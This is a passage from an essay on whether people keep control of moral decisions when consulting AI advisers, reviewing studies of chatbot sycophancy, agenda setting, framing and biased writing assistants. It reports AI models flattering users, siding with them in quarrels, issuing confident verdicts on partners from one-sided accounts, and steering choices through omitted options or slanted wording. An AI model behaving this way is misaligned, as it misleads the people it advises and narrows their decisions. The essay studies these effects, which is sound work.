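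For the second premise, the most useful experiment would be a reversed-advice test on a real moral decision. It would be hard to run ethically, since half of the daughters would be told to move their fathers out. Without it, studies of hypothetical cases give only a rough idea of the scale of the problem. Wolff's figures suggest that one person in ten takes whichever side the AI takes. With some of the models that Tennant and colleagues tested, swapping the order of the reasons reversed the AI's recommendation one time in five. If both rates held, the order of the reasons would determine the decision for about one user in fifty. Most people would still make up their own minds, but an adviser with hundreds of millions of users would decide a great many cases by accident, and few of the people affected would notice.

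## Advisers that agree with the user

An adviser that only repeats people's own moral opinions gives them no new opinion to adopt. Suppose the daughter tells a chatbot that she has more or less decided on the care home, and it replies that this is a loving and responsible choice. The chatbot has imposed no view on her, so the second premise seems to hold. But if she asked because she was unsure, she may now feel sure without having considered anything new.

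Chatbots often agree with users or reassure them whether or not the users are right, a habit researchers call sycophancy. It might protect people's moral choices from a philosophically weak adviser, or it might just stop people from examining those choices.

### A donation that hardly moved

The best evidence that talking with an AI can leave a moral choice unchanged comes from the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. Each decision-maker had a chance of winning £97 in a lottery and decided in advance how much of it to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. After exclusions there were 572 participants, of whom 423 made the decision and the others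 served as human advisers.

People gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 after talking to nobody. None of the differences was statistically significant. Those who received advice had named a provisional amount before the chat, and I calculate from the reported statistics that it accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. Only five people changed their donation by more than £50, two after talking to the AI and three after talking to a person.

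A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. To check this, Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 5.9 times as likely if human advice had no effect as if it had an effect of a plausible size. For AI advice the figure was 2.4, which counts as weak support for no effect. The AI group gave £4.6 less than the group without advice, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way. The AI could therefore have raised donations by £1 or cut them by £10, a third of what people gave without advice.

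The AI did have an opinion of its own, or at least a consistent answer. When the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In the chats, it named an amount 64 per cent of the time, and the average was much lower, at £36.7. Human advisers named an amount in a third of their chats, and their average was £35.9.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the human and AI advisers reached similar figures in different ways. The human advisers came from the same population as the people they advised, so they had similar ideas about a reasonable donation. The AI did it by accommodating each user's perspective. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plan in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers.

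This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would have required a second AI that kept recommending £97. Some of the lower figures may also not be flattery. If a user mentions that she is behind with the rent, an adviser has a good reason to suggest giving less than everything.

If the explanation is right, the result is only limited evidence about the second premise. The experiment compared advice with no advice, and the advice mostly agreed with what people already wanted, so it can't show that people would have resisted an AI that pushed them. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues had instructed to persuade did shift moral ratings. This experiment does show that a current type of chatbot, with no instructions to persuade, can discuss a real moral choice without changing it much. But it covered only one decision and one model, and the average chat with the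 AI lasted four minutes.

Participants, however, rated the AI as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and said its advice had changed their minds slightly more. The more an adviser seemed to agree with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. This was equally true of human advisers, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Splitting a lottery prize is an unusual moral problem because there is no opponent, whereas in a quarrel, an adviser that sides with the user also sides against somebody else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens then in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions in response to everyday requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether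 they have behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

The Reddit result has received the most attention. The researchers selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them. The human figure is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to reply with one of two verdicts and nothing else. Random verdicts would have favoured the poster about half the time. The models were clearly poor at predicting the forum's judgement, but this test alone does not establish that they were flattering anyone.

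Maier and colleagues also object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect an argument. A friend talking in person would probably be gentler. Meng's (2026) letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, also questions the study's methods and interpretation. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral source, and they got similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

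The donation experiment provides a fairer comparison because the human and AI advisers had the same task and similar instructions. The AI still affirmed people's plans far more often than the human advisers did. But the humans rarely challenged the plan openly either, doing so in 3 per cent of chats, while the AI never did. Human advisers also wrote about 65 words per chat, compared with the AI's 525, so many of them may have said too little to count as agreeing.

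The other half of the study by Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement influences people, and the Reddit objection does not affect it. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The AI had instructions to treat their actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable.

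In the live chats, people who talked to the approving AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the disapproving AI. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those also wrote a message to the other person, and half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. Believing the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no detectable difference to these judgements.

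People nevertheless trusted the approving AI more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. Stanford (2026) reported that participants considered the two kinds of AI equally objective. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

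Like other reversed-advice tests without a third group, these experiments can't show whether the one-point gap arose because approval made people more self-righteous, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as agreement.

A team that included two of the same researchers later did use a neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that supported users' views with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts with someone else. Those who had talked to the agreeing AI blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's perspective.

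A three-week trial with 1,364 people compared an agreeing AI, a neutral AI, and a challenging AI that questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. Users of the agreeing AI felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. They scored about the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility.

This suggests that much of the gap in the earlier experiments came from disapproval. The evidence is not conclusive, because blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of apologising, and the neutral AI may have seemed to agree. If it is right, the problem with agreement is more that it fails to make people think again than that it misleads them. That is a less serious fault, but it still matters to someone who asks for advice to find out whether she is wrong.

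### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experimenters choose the topic and tell people to consult the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise common patterns.

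One of their measures is "value judgment distortion potential", which is present when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. They call it a potential because the AI's judgement may still fit the user's own values. The rates below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
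| Moderate | Regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, which supports the second premise. But the total includes many conversations in which no moral question could arise, since about 40 per cent involved software development. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Even a rate of one in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day if a chatbot had 100 million conversations daily, the figure that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration.

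The researchers found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably been distorted. They rightly give this little weight, because they could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. A man who adopts a chatbot's view of his marriage has no reason to complain. If he gets divorced and regrets it two years later, he will probably tell someone else.

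The summaries of severe cases show how agreement and deference can combine. Users asked "am I wrong" or whether a partner was manipulating them, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users rarely objected. Claude had usually heard only the user's side, so its verdict largely depended on that account. But Claude sounded confident and seemed independent, so a user could easily mistake the verdict for a second opinion.

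Models may also echo some opinions more readily than others. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, asked three versions of GPT-5.4 to rate 25 morally ambiguous situations from −5 (not acceptable) to 5 (acceptable), with and without a user's opinion. They measured sycophancy as the distance the model moved towards the user's rating:

sycophancy = |B − T| − |I − T|

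B is the model's average rating when it is given no opinion, T is the user's rating, and I is the model's average rating when it is given T. Suppose a model rates a situation at 1, then moves to −2 when told that the user rates it at −5. The gap between their ratings shrinks from 6 to 3, so the model's sycophancy is 6 − 3 = 3.

The models moved most consistently towards users who condemned the behaviour. When users strongly approved of it, the models moved little or in the opposite direction. The strongest prompts also claimed a clear consensus, which a sensible adviser might treat as evidence, but the models followed mild condemnation even without that claim. The situations involved invented people, not the user. If the same pattern holds in private quarrels, a chatbot will be quicker to join in criticism of a user's sister than to accept a defence of her. It would then be adding a view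 of its own by selecting which of the user's views to reinforce.

Users seem to like handing over their moral judgements, at least at first. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, approval was above average when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, but below average when there were signs that values or actions had actually been distorted. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but does not expect this to solve the problem, because people often give up their judgement willingly and the model goes along with it.

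### Whether the question stays with the person

There is a respectable case for an adviser that agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. Suppose the daughter has spent a year talking to her father, his doctor and her brother, and has chosen the care home, though it saddens her. She now wants help with the forms. A chatbot that reopened the question would be tiresome, and if it was bad at moral reasoning, it might make her doubt a good decision for poor reasons. If the AI in the donation experiment had insisted on £97, the charity might have received more money, but the donations would have reflected the donors' own priorities less.

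This supports restraint more than agreement. Sharma and colleagues classify a conversation as having no potential to distort values if the AI offers several perspectives and helps the user work out what matters to them. An adviser can do that without pressing its own view or telling the daughter that she is right.

Agreement can also lead users to consider fewer reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or discuss that person's perspective. If the chatbot praises the daughter's plan without mentioning what her father would lose, she still decides based on her own assessment of the reasons, but she has assessed fewer of them.

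It can also make her more confident than she should be. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would still endorse her plan after careful thought. She believes that the chatbot approves of 80 per cent of plans that people would still endorse and only 40 per cent of plans that they would come to reject. Its approval should raise her confidence to 75 per cent, because the odds double from 1.5 to 3. But if it really approves of 87 per cent of both kinds of plan, its approval is not evidence either way and she should stay at 60. The 87 per cent comes from the donation chats, and the other figures are invented. She could easily make this mistake, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues thought that the approving and disapproving AIs were equally objective.

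How much harm this does depends on what she would have done otherwise. The agreeable chatbot may have done little harm if she would have decided alone, but if she would have phoned her brother, who thinks their father should stay at home, it may have replaced the one conversation that could have changed her mind. Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence for this worry. After discussing a personal problem with an agreeing AI, participants were more likely than those with a neutral AI to feel that they had talked about it enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Both effects were small, and in the three-week trial people with the agreeing AI spent no less time with others.

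Letting people choose their adviser would not remove the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds without labels, 55 per cent wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

An AI that agrees with its users therefore satisfies the second premise but does little for the safeguard. A user who has already thought a question through keeps her own decision. If she hasn't, the AI endorses whatever opinion she happens to hold when she asks, and she may not have answered the value question herself even though the AI didn't answer it for her.

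## Who sets the options and how they are described

An adviser can leave people's opinions unchanged and still determine which ones they can act on. Suppose a city with 40 traffic deaths a year asks an AI for ways to reduce them. The AI returns three options, each with a cost and a forecast, and recommends none. The council debates them and votes. The safeguard's third premise is that people set the options and how they are described, but here the AI did both.

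The AI could affect the vote without offering a moral opinion, for example by leaving an option out. If it drops every measure that has no published estimate of lives saved, the council may never discuss a night bus service that would keep drunk drivers off the road. The AI could also list the options in an order that favours one of them, or choose how to word them. It could describe the same plan as saving eight lives a year or as accepting 32 deaths a year.

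An AI adviser could also change the question. The city asked about deaths, but traffic engineers often measure safety in deaths per mile driven. Suppose people in the city drive 2 billion miles a year and 40 of them die, a rate of 20 deaths per billion miles. Crash barriers on the ring road would cut deaths to 36 without changing how much people drive, so the rate would fall to 18. Cheap buses would cut deaths to 32, but they would also cut driving by a fifth, to 1.6 billion miles, so the rate would still be 20. An AI that ranks options by this rate would shortlist the barriers and discard the buses, even though the buses would save twice as many people. Choosing a unit of measurement involves a value judgement, as choosing a discount rate does, but here the choice also determines whether the council hears about the buses.

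### Power over what comes up for decision

Political scientists argued about this kind of influence long before AI. In the 1950s and early 1960s, sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. Robert Dahl, the best known of these political scientists, recorded whose preferences prevailed in the major disputes in New Haven, Connecticut. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no elite was in charge.

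In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) replied that both camps had chosen methods that predetermined their findings. Counting who wins open disputes reveals only one face of power. The other is the ability to keep an issue from becoming a dispute, which the political theorist Lukes (2012) describes as "deciding what gets decided". If a town's biggest employer pollutes the river and no councillor ever proposes to regulate it, the employer will not appear among the winners of any vote.

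Bachrach and Baratz hold that a person or group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts, consciously or not. Their account can therefore also apply to an AI without goals. The AI that dropped the night buses from the council's options was not trying to get rid of them, and may have left them out only because nobody had published a study of them. The council's choice was still as narrow as if a taxi company had bribed the clerk to omit them.

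Dahl's method, like the reversed-advice test, cannot detect an option that was left out, such as the allotments in the vote on the railway yard. Complaints are not a reliable sign of a missing option either. Lukes points out that when nobody objects, an observer who looks only for open conflict cannot tell whether people agree or have never had the chance to disagree. A council that votes nine to nothing for crash barriers may think they are the best solution, or may not have been shown a better one.

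An AI does not exercise power every time it leaves out an option, because every list leaves out nearly everything. Failing to suggest a ban on shoes, for example, does not give it power over the city. A reasonable test of whether an omission matters is whether the people who make the decision, or the people who live with it, would have wanted to consider the option had they known about it. They would have wanted to consider the night buses, so that omission matters.

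### The order of the votes

Order can matter even if the list is complete and everyone has firm opinions. Suppose three councillors have to choose between lower speed limits (A), rebuilt junctions (B) and speed cameras (C), and they rank them like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | A | B | C |
| Baker | B | C | A |
| Clark | C | A | B |

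Adams and Clark both prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Adams and Baker prefer B to C, so B beats C. But Baker and Clark prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each councillor's own ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

Councils often vote on two proposals at a time and put the winner against the next one. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the councillors vote first on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. With these preferences, whichever proposal enters last is adopted, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

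The councillors could try to defend themselves by thinking ahead. In the first of these sequences, Adams can see that A will lose to C, her last choice, in the final vote. If she votes for B at the start, B goes through and then beats C, a result she prefers. But if all three councillors think ahead in this way, the three sequences produce B, C and A in turn, so each option still wins under one of them. Whoever sets the order can still choose the winner, as long as they know whether the councillors are voting strategically.

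Cycles are not very common. If each of the three councillors were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle would occur about 6 per cent of the time (12 of 216 combinations). A cycle cannot occur if the options fit along a single line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each councillor likes options less the further they are from a favourite point. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, no order of sincere pairwise votes can defeat it, but whoever sets the options can still prevent it from winning by leaving it off the list. Omission is therefore a more dependable way to steer the outcome than choosing the order of votes, and it requires no knowledge of how anyone will vote.

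The best-known test of agenda setting began in the 1970s with a flying club whose members had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Early discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about these. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, report that they were members and had the opportunity to shape the agenda. Plott (1986), in *Dimensions of Parallelism*, adds that only one member knew the agenda was designed to produce the fleet he liked best. The club followed the agenda and chose that fleet.

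This might have been luck, since the club might have wanted the same aircraft anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran a laboratory experiment. They constructed preferences similar to the club members', using a questionnaire the members had filled in after the meeting. To give volunteers these preferences, they paid each one an amount that depended on which option the group chose. They labelled the options with letters so that feelings about aeroplanes wouldn't interfere, and altered the preferences slightly to make it harder to steer the groups with an agenda. When they changed the agenda and kept the preferences fixed, the groups' decisions changed.

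According to the 1978 paper, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances" whose boundaries were not yet known. Plott also accepts that nobody can ever establish whether the agenda decided the club's own vote. But the person who designed the agenda had only an untested theory and a rough idea of what the other members wanted. An AI that has read all the councillors' speeches would usually know more.

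### The same facts in different words

Order matters most when a group votes, but wording can change what someone deciding alone chooses. The classic demonstration is the puzzle about 600 people in a disease outbreak, which Chandramouli and Gernand later gave to language models. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking students to choose between the certain option and the one-in-three gamble.

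When students were told that the certain option would save 200 of 600 people, 72 per cent of 152 chose it over a gamble. When other students were told that 400 people would die under that option, 22 per cent of 155 chose it. Both descriptions give the same outcome, and the gamble would also save 200 people on average (600 × 1/3 = 200). Because the researchers decided which description each student saw, at least half of the students would have chosen differently if they had seen the other one.

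Whether to risk 200 lives for a chance of saving 600 is a value question. A sensible person could answer it either way, but it is hard to see a good reason for her answer to change because someone described the options by how many would die instead of how many would live. Whoever worded the options did more to determine those students' answers than the students did.

Some psychologists defend the students. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the certain option sound better in the first version. If so, the students were reasoning well about an ambiguous sentence. That would not help the council much, because its members would still be basing their choice on something false that the writer had implied.

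### Rhetorical misalignment

A team at the University of Illinois and elsewhere has tried to define and measure the harm that an AI can do by its wording. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, describe a person who must choose between a safe default, with a payoff of zero, and a risky action that pays off if it works and costs something if it fails. The AI has information about which is more likely. Let R₀ be the person's average payoff without that information, R* the average payoff if she uses it perfectly rationally, and R the average payoff she actually gets after reading the AI's description. Then

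value the information could have had = R* − R₀

value lost through the wording = R* − R

Rhetorical misalignment occurs when R is lower than R*.

Suppose the city can rebuild a dangerous junction or leave it alone. A rebuild gains 4 points if it works and loses 6 if it doesn't. Rebuilding works half the time overall, so the average result is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Without more information, the council should leave every junction alone, so R₀ is 0. The AI has found that rebuilding works 80 per cent of the time at crossroads and 20 per cent of the time at roundabouts, and that the city has equal numbers of each. Rebuilding a crossroads therefore gains 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points on average, while rebuilding a roundabout loses 4. A rational council that knows this rebuilds only the crossroads and gains an average of 1 point per junction, so R* is 1.

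Suppose the AI reports all this truthfully, but describes the failures in such vivid detail that the council rebuilds only half of the crossroads. R falls to 0.5, which means the wording has destroyed half the value of the information. If the AI had written so enthusiastically that the council rebuilt everything, R would be −1, and the city would have done better to ignore the report.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues looked for such effects in medicine. They recruited 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience, and gave them questions from the American medical licensing examination. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight AI models, and could then change their answer. Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent. Averaged over the models, 2.8 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong. This rate was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro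 and 6.6 per cent for the worst of the small open models.

One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing needed no treatment. The AI's analysis mentioned that the wax might be contributing to "undiagnosed hearing loss", and the participant then switched to a wrong answer. The researchers interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, because the analysis had made one possible harm stand out.

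The experiment is a good illustration, but it cannot show how much damage the wording did, because no group read the same facts in neutral language. The models also got the answer wrong in 35 per cent of cases, and people who follow a wrong answer are misled by its content. Even when the model was right, though, people who had started with the correct answer abandoned it 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent when it was wrong. Participants explained their changes only after seeing the correct answer, so some may have blamed the wording to excuse a mistake. In 59 per cent of the explanations that the researchers could classify, people said they had changed their answer because they trusted the AI as an expert, and more neutral wording might not reduce that deference.

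To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the people with simulations. They prepared a pool of neutrally worded facts for each question and had each model write an analysis from the same pool. Another AI then answered the question twice, once with instructions to reason like a statistician and once with instructions to show common human biases. When three small models wrote the analyses, the AI scored about three to six percentage points higher with the statistician instructions than with the bias instructions. When the five larger models wrote them, the difference was below one point.

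Even this comparison probably reflects differences in content as well as wording. If the analyses differed only in style, the simulated statistician should have scored about the same with all of them, but it scored 94 per cent with Gemini's and 75 per cent with the weakest model's. The small models presumably garbled some facts or added bad advice. Changing words without changing content is hard. The paper's example of identical data described in two ways is "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects", but a patient can improve and also have adverse effects, or do neither.

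The more interesting result for the council comes from a version in which the models chose their own facts. When the larger models wrote the analyses, the two simulated readers disagreed on 10 to 19 per cent of questions, up from 1 to 6 per cent when all the models used the same pool of facts. The two versions differ in other ways, and a simulation told to be biased is a poor substitute for a councillor. Still, the result suggests that which facts a capable model selects may affect decisions more than how it phrases them.

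Applying the theory to value questions raises a deeper problem. Cheng, Chan and colleagues can say that wording caused a mistake because the examination has correct answers, and the formula assumes that everyone knows what each outcome is worth. The council may disagree about that. If Baker thinks a year of roadworks is a serious drawback and Adams thinks it is trivial, they have different values of R*, and there are no grounds for calling either one the true value. An AI that calls the roadworks "a period of disruption" or "a year in which two shops will probably close" is then influencing what they think the outcome is worth, and there is no correct answer to show which description misled them.

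### Words for people's own opinions

Lukes holds that power has a third form, in which it shapes what people want. An AI can come close to this if it supplies the words in which people express their views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, based on GPT-3, a model now long obsolete. Without telling the participants, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

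People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for its side in their posts. Laziness explains some of this, since the effect was largest among those who finished quickly. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences were affected too, and most participants wrote most of their sentences without help. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The hostile assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

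Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those whose opinion matched the assistant's said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those whose opinion it contradicted.

The researchers considered several explanations. The assistant may have raised arguments people had not thought of, so that they were responding to reasons. Or people may have inferred their opinions from what they found themselves writing. The researchers doubted that arguments fully explained the effect, because the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas people being persuaded would be expected to move towards it gradually.

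*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, a larger study from the same group at Cornell University, makes the second explanation less likely. It appeared in March 2026 and had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. The study covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's position even among people who used none of its text. These people cannot have inferred their opinions from words they didn't write, so reading the suggestions was apparently enough to shift their attitudes.

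This makes the effect look more like that of an ordinary one-sided leaflet, which is not a serious danger to society. But people who read a leaflet know that somebody is trying to persuade them and can allow for it. Teng and colleagues, who found that a chatbot could shift moral ratings, cite the Cornell study because its participants failed to allow for the bias even when they knew about it. The Cornell researchers warned some participants beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither did much to reduce the shift. A general warning doesn't supply the missing arguments, so someone who knows that a list of points about the death penalty is slanted still has only that list to work from.

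In both studies the researchers made the assistant biased on purpose, so the results show what a biased assistant can do, not how biased ordinary ones are. In the city, the danger would be an accidental bias that nobody had looked for. Suppose residents use an assistant to write to the council about road safety, and whenever they type "I am worried about", it suggests "speeding". The council would receive many letters about speeding and would reasonably take them as evidence that speeding was residents' main concern.

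### Summaries and shortlists

Governments already use AI to sort such letters. In May 2025, the British government announced that an AI tool called Consult had helped analyse more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the tool then assigned the responses to the themes. The government said the results were very close to those officials produced themselves.

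The officials' check is important because ministers will read the list of themes and not the 2,000 letters, so the list sets their agenda. But close agreement between the tool and the officials is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose three of the letters say that the last bus leaves twenty minutes before the pubs close, and the AI files all three under "other", as a tired official might well have done. If it sorts the rest correctly, it agrees with a careful reader on 99.85 per cent of the letters, but the best idea in the consultation is missing from the list.

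None of the experiments on wording or writing assistants tested what happens when an AI leaves out an option. Omissions are also harder to study than wording, because the researcher first needs a list of options that could have been included, and someone has to decide what belongs on it.

### Whether people would set a better agenda

Defenders of the safeguard can reply that people other than the decision-maker have long set the agenda. Civil servants usually draft a mayor's options, and they have habits, friends and budgets to protect. One of the flying club's own members carefully arranged its agenda. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that chairs of laboratory committees arranged the order of votes in their own favour, and that the other members barely punished them for it. An AI with no stake in the result could be fairer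 than any of these people.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks human agendas are neutral, but a weaker defence of the third premise, which requires people to set the options, whether well or badly. The council can summon an official, ask why the buses are missing and hear that the transport department hates the bus company. An AI can also answer that question, but the reason it gives may not be the real one.

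A blind spot shared by many cities is worse than separate blind spots of the same size. Suppose that officials in 100 cities each have an even chance of overlooking night buses. About 50 cities will consider them, a few will try them, and the rest can copy whatever works. If all 100 cities ask the same AI and it overlooks night buses, there may be no successful example to copy. The difference is smaller in practice, since officials go to the same conferences and a model's answers vary between conversations.

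Another reply is that users can ask for more options. It is easy to ask "What have you left out?", and a good model will often give a useful answer. This probably works well for options that the AI knew about and cut for length. It works less well if the AI also ranks the additional options by deaths per mile, because the buses will again come near the bottom. A user who suspects that the measure is the problem can ask for a different one, but by then she has done the difficult part herself. And if she asks for fifty options, somebody has to reduce them to a number that a council can debate in an evening, and whoever does so again decides which options the council sees.

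The best reply is that an AI may add options to the list. A traffic engineer in a small city knows the measures she has tried or read about, while a model has been trained on reports from hundreds of cities. The singing teacher learned about the risk to her vocal cords from a chatbot. In the medical experiment, people who read GPT-5.1's analysis changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 26 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 2 per cent. Many of those who corrected their answers must have overlooked something the analysis mentioned. Value questions have no answer key, but an AI that adds ten options and drops one could still leave the council with more control over the result than it had before.

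To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare AI lists with the lists people would otherwise have used, not with a perfect list. They could take fifty real problems like the city's and, for each one, have officials draw up one shortlist, an AI another, and officials working with an AI a third. Independent panels that included residents as well as engineers would compile a much longer list of serious options. The researchers could then count how many of those options reached each shortlist, and check whether the missing ones had something in common, such as being hard to measure or unpopular with drivers.

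They would also need to know which omissions mattered. They could give half of a group of councillors the original shortlist and the other half the same shortlist with one missing option restored. If 2 per cent of the second half chose the restored option, little was lost by leaving it out. If 30 per cent did, the original shortlist would have kept nearly a third of them from the option they preferred. The same test on the officials' shortlist would show whether the AI's was any worse. The test would also be worth running with two AIs that were equally good at traffic engineering but differed in how well they reasoned about values. The safeguard depends on weakness at philosophy being a protection, but the weaker AI might be the one that ranked everything by deaths per mile and never mentioned that there was another way to count.

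## The philosophical weakness of the people who decide

Suppose the city council has an AI that leaves nothing important off its list, words every option fairly and gives no opinions. The councillors still have to choose, and may choose badly. The safeguard's fourth premise is that people's own judgement is sound enough for the decision to count as theirs.

People's value judgements could be wrong or unstable. A landlord who asks an AI which of his tenants are least likely to know their rights, so that he can cheat them, judges wrongly, but he has a firm view of what he wants and the decision is his own. A juror who would have voted the other way if the lawyers had spoken in the opposite order has an unstable judgement. Her verdict may be just by luck, but it hardly rests on her assessment of the reasons, which casts doubt on whether it is really hers. The landlord's case doesn't raise that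 doubt, but it still matters because leaving value questions to humans is little comfort if they answer them terribly.

### Defending the opposite view

Some startling evidence of instability comes from an experiment that used a magic trick. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people walking through a park a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half the people rated general principles, and the rest rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

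The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. By then a slip of paper with the original statements had stuck to glue on the back of the clipboard. The page underneath reversed two of the three statements, so that "forbidden" had become "permitted", but the person's marks had not moved.

Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, but 69 per cent accepted at least one. To check whether they were merely going along with the reversed answers, the researchers gave transcripts of their explanations to three raters who didn't know the original answers. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer.

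Many of these opinions had seemed strong. The accepted reversals moved people's answers an average of 4.4 points along the scale, and people missed nearly a third of the reversals of statements they had marked 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

Still, the participants had good reason to trust the form. The answers were in their own handwriting, and the experimenter had just summarized their supposed views for them. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the opinions weren't real, since they would then have to say that half of the Swedish population has no view on the most prominent current moral issues. They add that some flexibility may be sensible in a person who knows how complicated a question is.

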